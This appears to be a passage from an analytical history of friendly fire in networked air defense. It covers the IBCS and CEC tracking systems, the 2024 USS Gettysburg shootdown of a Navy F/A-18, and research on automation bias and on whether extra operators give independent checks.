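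The air picture was also poor. During most of the sustained operations, the screens showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to find their targets. IBCS could not work effectively on Link 16, where it had significant problems with duplicate tracks and with deciding which unit should report a track. Soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the authorities responsible for identification and engagement. In 2005, the Defense Science Board had blamed the absence of these connections, and IBCS, which was designed to supply them, did not do so in its first user test. DOT&E had warned that IBCS was immature, but the Army went ahead with the test, then delayed the production decision until the contractor had fixed the software.

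DOT&E reported in fiscal 2019 that new software was more stable in early tests, and a second user test in 2020 also suggested improvement. But DOT&E reported that the air picture differed between operations centers in some events of the 2020 test. Pandemic travel restrictions had kept its staff from observing the test, and it had not finished analyzing the cause of the differences. Identical software produces identical pictures only if every center receives the same data at the right time.

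The Army split the next round of operational testing in two because it knew the software still had deficiencies. DOT&E's report on the wider program, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, says that testers found more deficiencies in the first phase, in early 2022. The contractor made changes before the second phase, which ended that October, and only data from the second phase counted toward the evaluation of how well the integrated defense worked. DOT&E judged the testing adequate for an evaluation but classified the findings. In April 2023 the program was approved for full-rate production and for a conditional release to a test battalion in the United States. A year and a half later, DOT&E was still recommending that the Army finish the corrections and show that they worked.

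A December 2021 contract for IBCS covers up to 160 systems for the Army and foreign partners, according to the Department of Defense. Poland has fielded IBCS with its Patriot batteries.

A new operational test of IBCS began in June 2025. *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports, from the Army's account, that soldiers using IBCS intercepted two maneuvering cruise missiles in the October flight test. A successful interception shows that the network can deliver accurate tracks to a missile, but it is little evidence that the network would protect friendly aircraft unless some were flying nearby that could plausibly have been mistaken for targets.

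DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) leaves the outcome open. Faults in the simulation meant to create realistic threats had delayed the test, and DOT&E expected the repeat runs to end in the first quarter of 2026. The results were to inform decisions on full release to operational Patriot battalions and on fielding in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. DOT&E planned to classify its next assessment too. Simulation matters here because live tests contain few aircraft. IBCS took part in the 2023 campaign, which DOT&E describes as almost entirely simulated, but had no operational test objectives of its own.

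### Who claims that it reduces fratricide

Few of the official claims mention fratricide. The Department of Defense credits CEC with more timely, accurate and continuous data, and the U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021) credits it with a single integrated air picture. Both claims are about tracks. Alexander's *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (2018), from a Navy program office, goes further and lists "consistent identification" among the benefits. Whetston worked for the Army team responsible for modernizing air and missile defense, and writes in *Integrating Sensory Precision with Fire Control* that IBCS dramatically improves the ability to identify threats.

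The most direct link to friendly fire came after the 2003 war with MEADS, then the planned successor to Patriot. FlightGlobal reported in 2004 that the program would give extensive attention to reducing fratricide. The Defense Science Board expected crews to have much better awareness of what was flying because MEADS would connect to other systems and have three radars per battery with all-around coverage. This was a reasonable judgment of the design, but no one could yet test the finished system.

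| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence | Public measure of misidentification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected batteries with wider radar coverage will know more about what is flying | Defense Science Board | The 2003 incidents and the MEADS design | None; MEADS was in development |
| CEC units build an identical identification picture | *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* | Sea tests in 1994 | None reported; the tests checked agreement |
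| CEC makes identification consistent | Alexander | The sharing of radar and IFF data | None in DOT&E's fiscal 2024 entry |
| IBCS dramatically improves the ability to identify threats | Whetston | The integration of sensors and weapons | None in DOT&E's public summary; the detailed findings are classified |

To measure misidentification, testers would have to fly friendly aircraft under difficult conditions, such as with failed transponders or outside their corridors, and count how often crews labeled them hostile with the network on and with it off. The Army may have done something like this in its classified tests. The unclassified summaries of the 2016, 2020 and 2022 tests don't report this rate.

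### Whether it would prevent a shootdown

The case for composite tracking is strongest where a misidentification begins with a bad track. Good sensor alignment and track association can remove the duplicate track of unknown identity that older systems may show beside an airliner. Two aircraft flying side by side can merge into one echo on a distant radar ahead of them, but a radar off to the side can separate them because they are at different ranges from it. Combining views from several directions could also help classify aircraft that look alike from the front but not from the side. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) illustrates how a network might do this with high-resolution radar profiles.

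A longer track history also helps. The age of the Tornado's track could have cast doubt on its missile label, which would have been especially useful to a crew that, according to FlightGlobal, was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Continuous tracking also preserves a good identification. If one ship gets a valid IFF reply before a mountain hides the aircraft from its radar, other radars can keep that reply attached to the right track.

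More units also have more chances to get a reply. In the example, 10 hostile aircraft and about 20 friendly ones are silent. Suppose that 15 of the 20 have working transponders and fail only because a wing blocks the signal or one ship's equipment misses it. If three ships query them from different directions, and each query fails independently, nearly all of the 15 will answer at least one ship. The network removes about three-quarters of the failures, leaving about 5 friendly aircraft silent along with the 10 hostile ones. But a silent aircraft is now twice as likely to be hostile as friendly, so operators have more reason than before to think the 5 friendly crews with dead transponders are enemies.

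The Tornado was probably one of those aircraft, so more queries would not have saved it. For the F/A-18 ten days later, a Sentinel radar could have supplied evidence that did not come from another Patriot. If the Patriots were tracking a phantom, the Sentinel might have detected nothing there. But a missing detection counts as evidence only if the radar should have been able to detect the object, and if the software or the crew takes the missing detection into account.

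CEC carries the same risk of common-cause error as SIAP's shared software model, because its computers apply the same calculations and doctrine to the same data. Separate computers protect the force if one breaks down, but not if the doctrine is too broad, as Patriot's missile criteria were in 2003, or if the association step attaches a hostile aircraft's history to a friendly one. Every crew will then see the same mistake on a smooth, continuous track, and that continuity will preserve the wrong label as well as it would a correct one. The display of contributing sensors could help an operator who suspects an error, but nothing about the track itself would make the operator suspect one.

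Composite tracking also lets a ship attack a target that its own radar has never detected. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes using networked aircraft to extend this to cruise missiles beyond the horizon. This is a great advantage against a missile flying just above the waves, but the firing crew may have no sensor of its own to check the track.

The laboratory expected another benefit that could endanger friendly aircrews. Navy commanders were keeping fighters and missiles in separate zones, which somewhat weakened the defense. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* predicts that a detailed shared picture will let both operate in the same airspace, with decisions made target by target. But separate zones protect a fighter even when its label is wrong. Suppose composite tracking halves the chance of misidentifying each friendly aircraft, but commanders respond by letting three times as many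 fly within reach of the missiles. Other things being equal, the expected number of shootdowns rises by half. Commanders could avoid this by keeping the zones and accepting a weaker defense, but they would give up part of what the Navy bought the system for.

All these benefits also require a working connection, which the battery in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked and IBCS did not reliably provide in 2016. A battery that expects to use other units' sensors but loses the connection may be no better informed than the one in Kuwait was.

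## Friendly fire over the Red Sea, 2024, and Kuwait, 2026

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed rebels in Yemen. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and another narrowly missed the second. Fortune (2024) noted that day that the mistake was puzzling because the ships in a carrier's group are linked by radar and radio.

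The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions redacted. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three contributing causes: too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across it, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The summary doesn't mention equipment, but the 152-page investigation describes serious faults in the systems that should have identified the jets.

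### The night of the strikes

The carrier and its escorts had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and the Gettysburg had joined them only on December 18. According to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, deployed as air and missile defense commander for the group. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had held a similar position in 1988, so in both cases the ship responsible for the group's air defense made the mistake.

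On the evening of December 21, the Truman launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, which the Gettysburg had no part in planning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the strikes, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. Air Force Times reports that the air wing's air defense briefing did not reach every unit and that the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it. The cruiser's crew was therefore ill-prepared to recognize the returning jets by their route and timing.

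The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, and Hodges was surprised enough to call his superiors and object. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the group then spent several hours defending itself. An American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The Gettysburg's crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles, and a Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online describes some confusion over whether the attack had ended.

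As the jets returned, the watch was changing in the cruiser's combat information center. The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The carrier's E-2D radar aircraft had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser's IFF was malfunctioning. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, but two were still in the air and appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown".

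At 23:25 UTC, when it was already December 22 in the Red Sea, the cruiser fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft. The pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected.

The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot used his afterburners, and the two men considered ejecting but stayed. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out, and they landed safely on the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) writes that this missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone on the cruiser aborted it, but the aircrew's account does not show that anyone did. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

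### What was wrong with the links and IFF

A fully working cruiser could have recognized the jets from their Link 16 reports, their IFF replies or their composite tracks in CEC. The Gettysburg had trouble with all three.

According to the investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Link 16 on the cruiser had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and the ship lost the link many times in the days and hours before the shootdown. Air Force Times describes one outage that night, from about 18:00 to just after 21:00. If those times are in UTC, like the launch time, Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, and that outage alone would not explain why the jets were still unknown.

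The cruiser also had a separate fault in how it handled the Link 16 messages in which aircraft report their own position and identity. The cruiser could therefore have failed to show a friendly jet correctly even while the link was working. The published excerpts do not establish whether the two jets' messages reached the ship that night.

The IFF faults were intermittent. Operators described stale IFF video, which suggests that old replies stayed on the screen, and Mode 5 replies that did not appear. Some IFF tracks spiraled. The IFF data also sometimes failed to correlate with CEC. In that case a jet could reply correctly and still not be labeled friendly, because the computer had not matched the reply to the jet's track. A stale reply could cause the opposite mistake if something else moved to where a friendly aircraft had been and was labeled friendly.

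*How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025) reports second-hand, from one account of the investigation, that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

It is less clear whether CEC itself was working. A blog post written before the investigation came out, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, claims that CEC was down that night, that the ship knew and failed to report it, and that a working CEC would have removed any chance of friendly fire. The investigation's published excerpts mention the correlation fault but do not confirm an outage. The claim that CEC would have ruled out friendly fire is too strong, because CEC could have given the crew a better track on each jet, but the jets could have stayed unknown if their IFF replies never attached to those tracks.

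The Washington Times reports that the operators who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF malfunction. This mattered because the meaning of a missing reply depends on how often the equipment fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles approach the ship. If IFF misses 2 percent of friendly aircraft, the crew should expect no reply from 0.4 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles, so a contact that doesn't reply is five times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft. If IFF misses half of the friendly aircraft, the crew should expect no reply from 10 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles, so a contact that doesn't reply is five times as likely to be friendly.

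Two operators could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same contact with no IFF reply if only one of them knew about the fault. The outgoing watch could have made the new watch safer without repairing the IFF, just by telling the new operators not to trust a missing reply. Investigators found that the crew acted on an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

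TWZ reports that information about the failures also did not properly reach senior commanders. But Air Force Times describes a series of IFF failures over several weeks that the strike group left essentially unaddressed, which suggests that at least some people outside the cruiser knew about them.

### Who knew the jets were friendly

The investigation's most important finding about the network is that watchstanders across the group, including people with no part in the cruiser's decision to fire, "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as reported in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The published material does not list what each of them knew, but it does identify some of the people who recognized the jets correctly.

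The clearest case is the lawyer on the strike group's staff, who noticed "blue tracks" where there had supposedly been an anti-ship cruise missile. This was at 23:25, the same minute as the first launch. Blue usually marks friendly forces, so at least one display available to the staff was showing the correct identity. But a lawyer advises commanders on the rules for using force and does not normally direct missiles, so the lawyer was not in a position to stop the cruiser.

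The source of the blue symbols is not known. Another unit may have received the jets' IFF replies or Link 16 messages, or somebody may have corrected the label by hand. It is also unclear whether the Gettysburg's operators could see the same symbols. If they could, they overlooked or disbelieved a correct label. Otherwise, the cruiser and the staff had different identities for the same aircraft, the kind of disagreement that the Single Integrated Air Picture program was meant to remove.

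The aircrews also knew they were friendly. After the lawyer noticed the tracks, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that crew members either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late for it to prevent the first shot.

For almost five minutes after the first report, the group's battle watch captain, who supervised the staff's watch, did not order anyone to cease fire, hold fire or break off an engagement. The delay was a serious failure, but it cannot explain the loss of the first jet. The cruiser fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26, so most of the five minutes passed after the second launch. The delay mainly endangered the third aircraft and any others still in the air.

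The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. He would have had about a minute at most from the first sign of trouble to get an order to the right people on the Gettysburg. This was possible only if his staff was already watching the engagement closely and the cruiser's crew was listening to the circuit he used.

The finding that people had enough time is more convincing for the minutes and hours before the first launch. The jets were approaching the carrier to land, so controllers on the Truman were presumably expecting them. The Gettysburg's crew believed that every friendly aircraft was already aboard, and one question to the carrier could have corrected this. TWZ reports that the carrier and the cruiser were giving aircrews conflicting information, which should have been a warning that the two ships understood the situation differently.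 The investigation also cites "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly.

The 2024 case partly resembles that of the frigate Sides, whose captain thought the Iranian airliner was harmless but did not object when the Vincennes announced that it would fire. In 2024, people did call for a cease-fire, but too late for the first jet, and their calls did not produce an order in time to protect the second. In both cases, links and radios gave some of the group a correct view, but it did not reach the captain before he fired.

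The published accounts do not describe another ship copying or confirming the Gettysburg's missile label. The strike group's staff may have had the same wrong label before the blue tracks appeared, but it is unclear whose display showed it or who attached it. The evidence therefore supports two of the three failures distinguished in this history: the cruiser was partly cut off from information that could have corrected it, and people who had that information did not use it effectively. It does not show the third, a wrong label spreading through the network and leading other units to fire.

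### The case against the captain

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They found that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him correct it. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

The evidence of inadequate training is strong. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and the two ships had been apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea during the deployment. The group had planned a 10-day exercise together, but a shortage of fuel supply ships on the East Coast cut it to two days. A strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," and complained that there had been no time to find out what did not work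 and try something else.

Training together would have helped prevent this mistake. Crews that regularly recover aircraft together learn what a returning jet looks like on each other's displays, which circuit to use for an urgent question, and whose voice to take seriously. Joint training could also have exposed the identification faults before combat. Still, more practice might not have been enough for operators who had just come on watch and did not know that their IFF was failing.

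The competing explanation is that the equipment misled the captain. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organization RAND, told Task & Purpose that because of the faults in IFF and in the Link 16 identity messages, the ship was not properly tracking aircraft and might misidentify them. He also said the operators were inadequately trained, and he considered the order to fire inappropriate. The investigation lists the condition of the ship's identification systems among the circumstances of Hodges's decision, which is hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown.

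Equipment faults explain why the jets appeared as unknown better than they explain why the crew decided the unknown contacts were missiles. An unknown track still has a speed, altitude, direction and history that operators can examine. The published accounts don't give those figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the jets resembled cruise missiles. A returning jet and a cruise missile would both have been heading toward the carrier, but the jet should normally become easier to distinguish as it slows to land, if the radar has tracked it long enough and someone is watching its speed. The helicopter landing may have shortened the track history by reducing the radar's coverage.

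Other ships had some of the same problems, which is another reason not to blame the equipment alone. A Navy surface warfare officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability fault was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in sustained combat, and Business Insider called the Gettysburg's shootdown the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea fighting. If many ships had the fault and only one shot down a friendly jet, something else must have contributed.

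This comparison is limited because nobody has published how often IFF failed on each ship or how many friendly aircraft flew near it. The Gettysburg also had several faults at once. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core system for working with other units, including problems with identification, track reporting and weapons coordination. Old equipment does not obviously explain these faults, since TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the Gettysburg was the first of its class to go through a deep modernization that included major air defense upgrades.

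Equipment faults can also prevent friendly-fire losses. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea misidentified an American MQ-9 drone and fired on it, but the missiles failed to reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The criticisms of the equipment and the crew overlap. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators criticized people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. People can rely too heavily on a display only if it is unreliable, and they can correct for that only if they know it is. The investigators thought Hodges could have understood and reduced both the equipment and training problems. That criticism is fair for a captain who had commanded the ship since February 2023, but it applies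 less to operators who had just taken over their consoles.

It also applies to his superiors. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, commander of U.S. Naval Forces Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that the strike group's equipment and lack of proficiency had created. An accurate assessment, he wrote, would have led people to question more and support each other better. The investigation's harshest criticism is of Hodges's final decision, but the best chance to prevent the shootdown probably came earlier. His superiors could have given the group more time together or restricted what the cruiser could fire at while its identification systems were unreliable. Restricting its fire would have carried a risk too, since real cruise missiles were coming at the ships that night.

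Hodges handed over command on January 30, 2025, after what the Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. Some reports say he was "relieved", a word the Navy uses for both routine changes of command and firings. The Navy has not published what disciplinary action it took against anyone involved.

The Navy's response addressed both explanations. A senior Navy officer said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident, and another official described 15 new training initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands. The Navy evidently did not think that replacing a captain or retraining a crew would be enough, but these measures do not show how much each cause contributed.

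### The F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, local time (March 1 U.S. Eastern time), Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses and said that all six crew members had ejected safely. According to later, more specific press reports, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down all three.

The two accounts are compatible, because a country's air defenses include its fighters. But readers could easily take "air defenses" to mean ground-based missile batteries, and the difference affects what can be learned from the case. If several batteries fired, investigators would need to find out whether they had shared a wrong label or had each misidentified the jets separately. If one pilot fired at all three jets, a single mistake confined to one aircraft could account for every loss.

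A single shooter does not rule out a network error either. A ground controller could have told the pilot that the aircraft were hostile, perhaps because of a wrong label on a shared display. The pilot could also have misidentified them from his own radar, from a missing IFF reply or by sight. Central Command's attribution and the reports of a single fighter do not show which of these happened, what identity the F-15Es had on American displays, or whether anyone tried to warn the Kuwaitis. The evidence therefore establishes friendly fire between allies, but not a failure of the network that connected them.

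## Whether more operators on one display provide independent checks

Armed forces usually assign several people to an air picture, partly so that one can catch another's mistake. Yet many people around the Gettysburg had the information to stop its crew and did not stop them in time. Extra operators give less protection the more often they make the same mistake together.

### Three operators and one faulty display

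Suppose, for illustration, that each of three operators misses 10 percent of wrong labels. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000 wrong labels (0.1³).

If half of each operator's misses occur because the display leaves out the one fact that would expose the error, nobody looking at that display can catch those errors. About 5 percent of wrong labels then get past all three operators, 50 times as many as before.

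If c is the share of wrong labels that the display hides from everyone, and p is each operator's chance of missing one of the rest, then:

chance that all n operators miss = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

In this example c is 5 percent and p is about 5.3 percent. One operator misses 10 percent of wrong labels, two together miss 5.3 percent, three miss 5.01 percent, and ten miss 5 percent. The second operator nearly halves the misses, but more operators barely help because the miss rate is already close to c and cannot fall below it.

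### Three reports of one missile

Bayes' rule shows how much a shared cause weakens the evidence from agreement. Each new report that a track is a missile multiplies the odds that it is one by the probability of the report if the track is a missile, divided by the probability of the report if it isn't. If a station reports every real missile and wrongly reports 2 percent of other tracks as missiles, its report multiplies the odds by 50.

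In an invented example, the prior odds that a track is a missile are 1 to 1,000. One report raises them to 50 to 1,000, a probability of about 5 percent. Two independent reports raise the probability to 71 percent, and three raise it to over 99 percent.

But if one cause produced all three reports, the second and third add no evidence, just as querying a dead transponder again adds none. The probability that the reports are right stays at about 5 percent. An officer who treats them as independent will be almost certain they are right when they are probably wrong. In April 2003, three Patriot stations agreed that a track was a missile, and their reports may well have had a single cause.

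Stations' errors can also overlap partly. Suppose that when one station wrongly reports a missile, each of the others does the same 80 percent of the time. Each extra report then multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and three reports give a probability of about 7 percent that the missile is real. If the others repeat the error only 20 percent of the time, three reports give about 56 percent. A crew would need a figure for this overlap to judge how much agreement should count, and the display doesn't provide one.

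### Two-person crews in the laboratory

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested whether a second person catches errors that an automated aid causes. *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes students using a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick and watched gauges and a map, while the aid announced events and recommended responses. The students knew the aid was sometimes wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

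One experiment compared 80 students, some with the aid and some without it. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while those without it missed 0.18 of them, so the aid caused most of the misses. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

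Two people could still have caught different errors. In the next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, using the joystick and buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing two-digit multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties.

Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Crew size made no significant difference to either figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000, concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to make each kind of error.

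An independent check should have noticeably reduced errors. If one person follows a wrong instruction 54 percent of the time, and a second person with the same error rate can independently stop it, the pair should follow it only about 29 percent of the time, or on fewer than 1.8 of the six instructions. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would probably have detected a drop that large, though it could easily have missed a drop of half an error.

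The participants were students with brief training, so their error rates don't predict those of a missile crew. The second student was also busy with multiplication problems, but operators on a real watch are busy with radio calls and paperwork. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center also found automation bias in two-person pilot crews, but it didn't test pilots working alone, so it could not measure what the second pilot added.

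Skitka also tested several remedies. Crews told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions, and crews told that they must check followed 3.31. Crews taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect, and none of the remedies reduced the number of missed events.

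### Less effort when someone else is watching

A second person may also fail to help because people often put less effort into shared tasks, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, studied this with 36 participants doing tasks modeled on a chemical plant's control room. One task was to check a highly reliable automated process. Some participants believed they were the only operator, and others believed a crewmate was checking it too.

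*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a version of the experiment with an added group that expected the researchers to track each member's performance and tell them the results. Participants who thought they had a crewmate but did not expect this feedback checked the process less often and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. Expecting feedback reduced the effect.

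*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that also measured each pair's combined results. People who shared the task without expecting individual feedback found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than those of one person working alone. When people sharing the task expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

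Reduced effort can cancel the benefit of a second person even if the two never make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a person working alone finds 90 percent of failures. If sharing the task lowers this by a quarter, each member of a pair finds 67.5 percent. Together they find 1 − 0.325², or about 89 percent, slightly less than one person working alone. Separate displays would not help, because the loss comes from each person looking less carefully.

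A supervisor may find it difficult to tell whether an operator is checking a track attentively or only looking at it. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes an experiment in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components for faults, some alone and others after a robot had inspected them. The researchers thought that people working after the robot had searched the components as much as before but with less attention. If so, a record showing that an operator opened a track's details would be weak evidence that the operator had thought about them.

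The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers exposed pilots to failures of airline-style automation in simulated flights. Making pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. The same thing may have happened to the Vincennes operators who recalled a military IFF reply.

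### Whether people take a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a set of visual features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The instructions described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and its recommendations were sometimes wrong.

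Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time, somewhat more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. They were most willing to follow a thoroughly tested human adviser, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred an AI to a human.

Among people who received AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But their measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to correct, so it shows how often people deferred to the AI but not how often they were wrong to do so.

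The participants' own judgments were also poor. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, while guessing would have produced 2.5. If an operator is right 53 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct, their opinion multiplies the odds by only 0.53 ÷ 0.47, or about 1.13, so even a completely independent opinion should hardly change what a crew believes.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is better evidence about how new operators might treat an AI's advice than about whether a crew would catch the AI's mistakes. They argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, but that is doubtful for trained crews, who should do much better than chance, work together, and operate weapons that may kill someone.

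Horowitz (2026) suggests, in an article on AI and nuclear stability, that automation bias may become less likely as knowledge and experience grow. This fits the upper end of the survey's curve but also implies a difficult period while operators have only a little experience. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, put less weight on individual experience. They argue from case studies, including Army and Navy air defense, that organizations can reduce the bias through training, design and procedures.

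### The Black Hawks over Iraq, April 1994

On April 14, 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS crew directing aircraft in the area knew the helicopters were there.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation based partly on more than 160 interviews, reports that the helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser in a zone the coalition had closed to Iraqi aircraft. The F-15 pilots were supposed to enter the zone before other aircraft and make sure it was clear of enemies, but they did not know the helicopters were already inside. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the daily flight order contained no detailed information about the helicopters.

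The pilots detected two contacts on radar and could not identify them electronically. They reported this to the AWACS twice, and nobody aboard told them about the Black Hawks. Each pilot then flew past once to look, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him. According to The Human Diver, a diving trainer's blog, the lead pilot made a last IFF check before firing and got no friendly reply. The engagement took eight minutes.

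In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook examines why so many people failed to prevent the 1994 shootdown of two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. He attributes the AWACS crew's inaction partly to diffuse responsibility, in which nobody may act because everyone is responsible. He calls the belief that extra people automatically provide backup the "fallacy of social redundancy".

The sequence of events fits his analysis. The pilots could take the AWACS crew's silence to mean that no friendly aircraft were nearby. The AWACS crew could leave identification to the pilots, who were about to see the helicopters themselves. And the lead pilot could take his wingman's silence for agreement.

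Silence is useful evidence only if the other person would have spoken up about a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AWACS crew warns pilots about a friendly aircraft 95 percent of the time. Silence then divides the odds that one is present by 20. If the crew warns them only 20 percent of the time, silence reduces those odds by a fifth. The F-15 pilots had no way to know how reliably the crew would warn them that morning.

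The Airborne Command Element aboard the AWACS, which represented the commander of the air operation, also had the authority to stop the intercept. The pilots' orders required them to report unidentified aircraft to it, but they did not. The Air Force's investigators cited testimony that the command element had no power to decide such encounters, but GAO found that this was wrong and that the investigators had evidence to the contrary. The investigators also concluded that the command element knew about the intercept. If so, the authority to stop the pilots and the knowledge that friendly helicopters were in the area were on the same aircraft, but nobody used that knowledge to stop the intercept.

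The wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded a fighter squadron, and the lead pilot was a captain, so deference to rank does not easily explain the wingman's silence. But the lead pilot was in charge of the pair in the air, which may have mattered more than rank.

In the Black Hawk case, the AWACS crew had information that the pilots lacked, unlike the three operators in the calculation, who all depended on one faulty display. Diffuse responsibility was only part of the explanation. Snook describes the AWACS crew as a weak team and asks why the task force had never properly integrated the Army's helicopters with its air operations. A stronger crew might have warned the pilots even without a clearer division of duties.

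The military made hundreds of changes afterward, including adding the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily order. Pilots then got some of the information directly and no longer depended entirely on someone else remembering to pass it on.

### When a second person helps

A second person does sometimes stop an engagement. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, a command element told F-15 pilots to "knock off" an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft because it might be a trap. The pilots ignored the order at first, and the operation's director later reminded pilots that they had to report to the command element. The order was meant to protect the F-15s, not a misidentified friend. In a closer example, by Riggs's account, a Raytheon employee shouted at soldiers in Kuwait not to shoot at a missile symbol.

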